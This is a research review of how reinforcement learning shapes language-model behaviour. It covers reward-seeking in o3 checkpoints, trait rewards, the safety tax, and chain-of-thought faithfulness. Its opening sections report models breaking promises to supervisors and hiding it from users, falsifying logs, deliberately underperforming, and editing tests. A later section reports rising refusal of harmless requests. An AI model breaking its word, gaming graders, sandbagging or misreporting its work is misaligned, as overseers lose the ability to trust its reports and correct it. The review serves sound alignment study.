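R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is the rate when their preferences are swapped. A positive Δ means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. Rates of 60% and 40% give a Δ of 0.81, and equal rates give zero. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Besides loops, the researchers tested single and double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors.

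They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model had also favoured the grader. So a change in Δ between two versions of a model is better evidence than a single value.

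The researchers tested four checkpoints of o3, saved at different points in capabilities-focused training, without any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the pull towards the grader grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents about authority. The increase in the pull towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the more complex ones.

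### The broken promise

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

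| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In one rollout, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, broke it by using the tool and did not tell the user.

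The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded task completion barely changed its behaviour. The opposite belief had a large effect, cutting the rate of broken promises to 9%. An evaluator who saw only the 9% result might conclude that the model valued honesty, but it was following the grader against leadership's stated wishes.

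A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later. The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained with faulty coding rewards until the models edited the test files. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something more general than the exploit.

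The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The method took many attempts to get right, and fine-tuned copies sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs in complex environments. A small gap on a new model could mean that the model does little reward-seeking or that the implant failed. More capable models may also detect implanted beliefs, which would make the method less useful.

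### What safety training changed in o3

The released version of o3 did receive safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the product. OpenAI's researchers compared the late checkpoint with the released model on some of the same tests, and the results varied widely:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
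|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, which gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The improvement on the logs could mean that o3 learned to act well for good reasons or that it stopped writing its reasons down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which was true. They warn that training directly against metagaming in the chain of thought could teach a model to hide it. Penalties for detected cheating carry the same risk.

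In everyday use, metagaming was rare in text that the researchers could read. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The effects of safety training may also wear off. A discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that models reasoned more about reward when given further capabilities training after safety training, though the researchers had not studied this closely.

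Reinforcement learning may also have affected how hard a later model worked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research than on comparable capabilities research, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding good traits

Rewarding good behaviour might make a model behave better in general, just as rewarding cheating can make it behave worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in June 2026. They chose 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. In one, a good answer would correct an unsupported medical claim. In another, it would suggest introducing a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation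 had its own grading criteria.

The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Its scores on science, mathematics and programming did not fall.

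To test whether the effect carried over from one subject to others, the team trained another model with added conversations only about health. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in the chain of thought rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

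To separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven, so the gains depended on the trait rewards.

The new model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals explain only part of the gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered.

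The model may also have become better at recognising tests, which is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the evaluations used prompts from real use, and the new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Its scores on the other 37 must have risen by about 11.5 points on average. Those 37 may have left more room for improvement, but a model that behaves best when it suspects a test would produce the same difference. Contrastive documents like those used on o3 could help by showing whether the model stays honest when it believes that the grader no longer rewards honesty.

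The new model's good behaviour was also harder to undo with a prompt. On five health evaluations, telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the standard model's score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the difference was not simply due to the new model being less responsive to instructions.

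In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The new model lost an average of 0.10 points on three broader alignment evaluations, while the comparison model lost 0.36. However, the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change.

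OpenAI did not release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO with 512 rollouts per step, and reproduced the main results. The model showed the desired traits in subjects left out of its training, improved on alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful role-playing prompts better. The effects were much weaker in two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better training conversations than the ones they built.

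## Combining safety training with reasoning training

Safety training and reasoning training can each undo some of the other's effects. A developer has to decide whether to train for safety before reasoning, after it or alongside it, and whether to use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### The safety tax

The simplest plan is to train reasoning first and add safety at the end. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this reduces reasoning ability. They started from s1.1-32B, an existing reasoning model made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked reasoning. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, comparing two datasets: DirectRefusal, which puts a short stock thought before each refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA (graduate-level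 science questions), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts.

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues called the loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

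T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is the average reasoning score, θ₀ stands for the parameters before safety training and θ for those after it. DirectRefusal cost 30.9 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain cost 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for losses in programming and conversation as well, and calls them inevitable.

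Other models' reasoning scores fell by very different amounts. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, while a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model had written SafeChain's reasoning. Their harm figures need some caution because their example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, so the 60.4% may include many answers that few people would consider dangerous.

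In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues tested the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. They had s1.1-7B restate the safety examples in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the restated versions. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal examples cut its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on the restated ones cut it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 96.3% with the restated examples and 99.5% with the originals. The smaller loss of reasoning accuracy fits earlier evidence that models forget more as training moves them further from where they started. Even with restated examples, the tax was between 9 and 16 points on the three datasets tested. They also found that ten examples were enough to bring back refusals, so the model had apparently kept most of its knowledge of what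 to refuse.

### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

If unfamiliar text is the problem, reinforcement learning should help, because the model trains on its own answers. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, taken from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning used STAR-1's answers, while reinforcement learning discarded them and used a public reward model to score the model's own. AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

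| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| with SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| with SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest model in both model families, but its lead was small compared with the effect of changing the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SafeChain instead of STAR-1 lowered its AttaQ score to 0.49, well below its score before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also lowered Qwen3-8B's GPQA score by about a point, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not. None of the benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests, so part of the safety gain could be excessive caution.

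Jia and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's entropy, or uncertainty about what comes next, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a reasoning model may change course. On harmful prompts, both methods lowered this entropy in the 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME problems, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 3.12 to 2.73, while it was 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They infer that supervised fine-tuning limits exploration and so damages reasoning. But the fine-tuned model's AIME accuracy had not fallen, so this explanation fits their results poorly.

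*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using supervised training on answers the model writes itself. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model wrote its own reasoning and refusal. It answered harmless prompts without the instruction. A safety classifier discarded unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest with the instruction removed. On Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

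The instruction was essential. Without it, the team sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of prompts on which the model needed no further training. Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe when trained on this data.

Lee and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, with the safety classifier's score and a format check as the reward. The failure rate in the table averages how often a model gave harmful answers on three benchmarks and how often it refused harmless prompts on a fourth.

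| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Failure rate | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

Jia and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models safer than supervised training did, while Lee and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning preserves reasoning well. They most likely disagree on safety because they used different supervised data. Jia and colleagues trained the model to imitate another model, while Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, trains the model on its own answers, which is also one of reinforcement learning's main advantages. The studies also used different algorithms and rewards, and Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with the reinforcement learning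 algorithm GRPO on only one very small model. Both methods may look safer than they are, because the tests judged harmful answers with the same kind of classifier that had filtered ThinkSafe's data and scored GRPO's rollouts.

Their results also differ for ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1. It doubled the safety score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Jia's tests, but in Lee's it reduced harmful answers on HarmBench only from 57.0% to 53.0%. Lee and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Using LoRA may have weakened their STAR-1 baseline.

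GRPO learns nothing from a harmful prompt if the model refuses in every rollout or complies in every one. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that this happened more often as training made the models' behaviour more consistent, even though some of it was still unsafe. A short supervised stage can provide the first refusals, and Lee and colleagues suggest using ThinkSafe's data for this. Examples written by the model itself are therefore an easy place to start if it can already identify harmful requests. They would help less with a base model that has had no safety training.

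### Training safety first

A developer can also start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and then train its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues did this with supervised training, harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, harmful answers rose by 24.8 percentage points after supervised reasoning training but fell by 3.2 points after RLVR.

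The average hides some losses. On the largest of the five safety tests, with 1,000 prompts, the rate fell for only two of the six RLVR models. Both came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had given harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts before training. The other four became less safe, by between 0.6 and 5.8 points. The fairest comparison is between the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Reasoning training | Harmful answers |
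|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 15.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 27.5% |
| SFT (s1.1-32B) | 50.3% |

RLVR damaged safety here too, but much less than supervised training did. Some of the difference may reflect how much each model changed. The supervised models had learned from long reasoning by other models, and one of them, s1.1-32B, gained more than 20 points of reasoning accuracy in Huang's tests. Cho and colleagues describe the reasoning gains of their RLVR models as modest at best.

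They also offer a theory. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the share of safe answers to a prompt changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w], with w = exp(g/β)

where s is the chance that a given line of reasoning ends safely, g is the chance that it earns the reward, and the covariance and average run over the starting model's lines of reasoning. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the formula treats each prompt separately. It can't show how training on arithmetic affects the answer to a question about explosives.

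For cases where safety and success are related, Cho and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much safety can change. With a very small β, such as the 0.0001 they used for their 7-billion-parameter models, the limit is close to √(1/p − 1) if each line of reasoning either always or never succeeds, where p is the starting success rate. At p = 20% the limit is 2, but a share can't change by more than 1, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

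A model can both reason well and be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. It also found that post-training and distillation can make models less safe.

### Training both together

The third option is to mix safety and reasoning problems in the same training run. SAVeR², which Sun and colleagues published in November 2026, starts with supervised fine-tuning on answers to 100 harmful prompts, then runs GRPO on a mixture of harmful requests, mathematics, code and general questions. For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores the response on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful alternatives.

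Sun and colleagues then adjust the updates to protect reasoning. Let g_s be the direction that improves safety and g_r the direction that improves reasoning. For a small step, the safety update changes reasoning in proportion to the dot product g_s · g_r. When this is negative, the trainer replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning. If g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8), the new safety direction is (0, 0.8). It keeps 80% of its length and no longer harms reasoning, at least for a very small step. The trainer also favours reasoning problems that conflict little with safety, so that it has less to remove.

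| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average safety | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| GRPO with a single safety score | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

General ability fell by only 0.7 points on average, and in tests with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters the average rose. Sun and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the loss, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. It was 30.1% without the reasoning problems in the mixture and 32.5% without the adjustment to the updates. Both parts probably help, though the differences are small for single runs. Plain GRPO produced a less safe model here than fine-tuning on STAR-1 did, whereas Jia and colleagues found the opposite with a different reward.

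Much of the remaining loss of helpfulness comes from refusing harmless requests. The model in the table seems to be the version trained without harmless prompts, since its scores on two safety benchmarks match that version's exactly. That version refused 47.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.7% before safety training. Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for recognising that they are safe and answering them, reduced this to 22.3%, but average safety on the two benchmarks fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. A developer who measures the tax only on mathematics and code would miss these refusals.

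### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A model can reason unsafely and still refuse. In its chain of thought, it may work out how to carry out a harmful request, or include the dangerous details, before declining. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this rollout scores as well as one in which the model recognised the danger at once, and the update reinforces both chains of thought.

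*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade et al., 2026) measured how often a model's reasoning is safe but its answer is unsafe, or the reverse. Reasoning counted as safe if a sentence recognised the harm and turned towards refusal, or if a classifier found nothing harmful in the whole text. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, the reasoning and answer disagreed in 26.2% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 2.6% from a newer 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and none from GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it, as an attacker might, the newer DeepSeek model's rate rose to 33.2%, mostly because its reasoning became unsafe while its answers stayed safe.

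Zhou and colleagues call this "deceptive safety alignment", although a mismatch does not show an intention to deceive. They attribute the mismatch to rewarding final answers, and found that the models' internal activity differed more clearly between harmful and harmless prompts at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. This finding is suggestive at most, because a model starting its answer can draw on its whole chain of thought, which could make the prompts easier to tell apart under any kind of training. The DeepSeek models they tested had learned by imitating R1's responses, so a reward for final answers could have affected them only indirectly.

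Their remedy, SARA, rewards both parts. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

R = ½ · R_cot · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_ans

R_cot and R_ans are a classifier's safety scores for the reasoning and the answer. N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number before the model first recognises the harm and turns away from it. If it never does, k equals N. Suppose the reasoning scores 0.8 and the answer scores 1. A model that turns away after 5 of 20 sentences gets a reward of 0.8, with 0.3 for the reasoning and 0.5 for the answer. A model that never turns away in its reasoning gets 0.5, even though its answer is just as safe. For harmless prompts, the reward depends on how little the model refuses in its answer.

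The researchers compared SARA with RECAP, a similar method that rewards only the final answer, on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| | Safe reasoning | Safe answers | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the opening: RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Attacker writes the opening: SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
| Ordinary prompts: RECAP | 71.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary prompts: SARA | 72.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

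SARA helped considerably under attack. With ordinary prompts, it barely changed the reasoning and unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 4.6%, a poor tradeoff for a developer who never shows users the chain of thought. The judge that identified safety-aware sentences during training also helped measure safe reasoning afterwards, so Zhou and colleagues may have overestimated the gain. More generally, penalising undesirable thoughts can teach a model to hide them instead of removing them.

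### Whether the written reasoning leads to the answer

Safe-looking reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it is connected to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) used two measures to test whether RLVR produces such reasoning.

Causal importance asks how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With T tokens in the full chain,

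causal importance = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities agree and grows as they differ. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability from the first token to the last, causal importance is zero, however thoughtful the text looks. If the probability stays at 10% until the very end and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

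Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning contains enough to determine an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing, but a low score is a clear sign of vague reasoning.

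Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it for correct answers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The model may not have needed to reason on the tasks where both measures ended low. It did about 5 points better on those tasks when the team trained it to answer immediately rather than to reason first. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better when trained with reasoning. Low causal importance is therefore not a sign of dishonesty, but it does mean that the chain of thought reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

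A little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped. The team chose eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. Sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. Examples from another model can make reasoning easier to check, even though similar data caused much of the safety tax.

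Yu and colleagues also added each measure to the reward:

r = r_correct + α · sufficiency, or r = r_correct + β · causal importance

Here β is a weight unrelated to the KL penalty. With either weight set to 1, the rewarded measure rose, the other generally rose too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and repeated the test. On tasks the model almost never solved, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, since it carries no information about the right answer.

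A model could raise its causal importance score by delaying its commitment to an answer it could have given at once, and the check on copied questions does not cover this. The experiments also used puzzles and mathematics, where a verifier can work out a definite answer. Applying the same cuts to refusals would show whether a model trained with SARA declines because of the danger it describes or was already going to decline before describing it.

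## Learning from preference pairs, filtered answers and teachers

Recipes that combine safety and reasoning training often add supervised examples to reinforcement learning. Other methods take parts out of the reinforcement learning loop but need something else instead:

| Method | What it removes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | The separate reward model and new samples during training | Pairs of answers with a recorded preference |
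| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Updates from failed answers | A way to check answers, and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| On-policy distillation | The single score for a whole answer | A teacher model with readable token probabilities |
| Self-distillation | The single score and the separate teacher | Feedback in words, or a correct answer |

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, replaces the two stages of RLHF with one supervised loss. The derivation starts from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Solving for the reward gives

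r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the term with Z(x), so it cancels. Let y₁ be the preferred answer and y₀ the rejected one. Putting the policy π in place of π_opt and taking the negative logarithm of the predicted probability gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)))

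To compute the DPO loss, a developer only has to run the policy and the reference model on stored preference pairs. The policy also serves as the reward model, with β · log(π / π_ref) as its implied score, so DPO inherits any bias in the raters' choices.

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Suppose both answers start at 10% and β is 0.1:

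| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer doubles | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.659 |
| Both answers fall | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.585 |

The loss is lowest when both answers become less likely, even though the preferred one is then half as likely as before. The probability they lose goes to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be worse than the rejected one.

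A DPO update that lowers the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of a preferred answer with similar wording, because all answers share the model's parameters. If each answer had its own adjustable score, the update would always raise the preferred answer. Developers often counter this problem by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. They can also collect new pairs from the current policy, but this brings back the sampling that DPO had removed.

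### Fine-tuning on filtered correct answers

When a program can check answers, a developer can sample many attempts, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. DeepSeek did this between two rounds of reinforcement learning for R1, using about 600,000 filtered reasoning examples.

The method is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. If the model solves a problem with probability p, fine-tuning on its own fresh correct answers moves the parameters in the direction

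∇ log p = ∇p / p

while reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 moves them along ∇p. The direction is the same for a single problem, but the weights differ. If the developer keeps the same number of correct answers for every problem, one that the model solves 10% of the time counts ten times as much as it would in reinforcement learning. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, prove a related result. For one prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gradient has the same direction as fine-tuning on samples from the KL-penalised optimum. The match holds only at the start, because stored answers go out of date as the model changes.

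A filter that checks only the final result can let through answers that are bad to learn from. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct answers. Its AIME 2024 score changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when the answers had been written in the normal way, but fell to 20.2% when they had been written with the solution in the prompt. The answers written with the solution were equally correct but about a sixth as long, and they contained few expressions of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss in five models fine-tuned on their own correct answers with the doubt suppressed. The score of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

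### A teacher that scores every token

A model has no correct answers of its own to learn from on problems it never solves, but a stronger model may be able to supply those answers. DeepSeek found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after a long run of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's answers. It concluded that small models gain more from a strong teacher than from their own reinforcement learning.

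Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has the usual weakness of imitation, since the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it. The score for each token yₜ is

aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 3%, the score is log(0.03 / 0.6), or −3.0. If both give it 90%, the score is zero. The average score over the student's own samples equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, so training to raise the score moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher does not have to generate any text, because one pass over the student's text produces all the scores. Training can also use unfinished answers.

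Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives an example about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint:

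| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

The Qwen team points out that only distillation raised the score with 64 attempts. However, the competition has 30 problems, so the rise is only one more problem solved. The large difference in compute is more convincing evidence for distillation, though it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

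Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tried to reproduce the result. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with another model's answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. That would have taken 9 times as much computation as distillation if the teacher's answers already existed, or 30 times as much if the computation for producing them is included. Both estimates come from extrapolating the fine-tuning curve. The company did not run reinforcement learning itself, but judged from Qwen's figures that it would take about as much computation as the extra fine-tuning.

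Later experiments support the advantage for small models. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained with GRPO for 105 steps. A variant of on-policy distillation raised the student from 10% to more than 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 updates. GRPO without the teacher brought the student to about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. Ordinary on-policy distillation was less dependable than the variant. On a set of logic puzzles, it improved the student at first but collapsed midway through training.

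Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's score "unhackable", since a student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. But if the teacher has learned to cheat on unit tests, the student will be rewarded for cheating too.

### The same model as teacher

Developers of the most capable models have no stronger teacher. In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed to use the model itself, with extra information in its prompt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), starts like GRPO, with a group of attempts at each problem. When an attempt fails, the trainer puts the error message into the prompt, along with a correct attempt from the same group if there is one. It then recalculates the probability of each token in the failed attempt. The loss is

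L = Σ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where f is the feedback and the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. The trainer holds the right-hand distribution fixed, so the model without feedback moves towards the model with feedback.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." In Python, a range stops just before its second number, so the fix is to delete the `+ 1`. With invented probabilities, and treating `+ 1` as a single token, the scores after `range(1, n` might be:

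| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+ 1` | 95% | 10% | −2.25 |
| `)` | 4% | 88% | +3.09 |

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. The rest of the function was fine, so its tokens score close to zero. The update therefore lowers the probability of the mistake and raises that of the right alternative, even though the model never wrote it. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the failed attempt equally.

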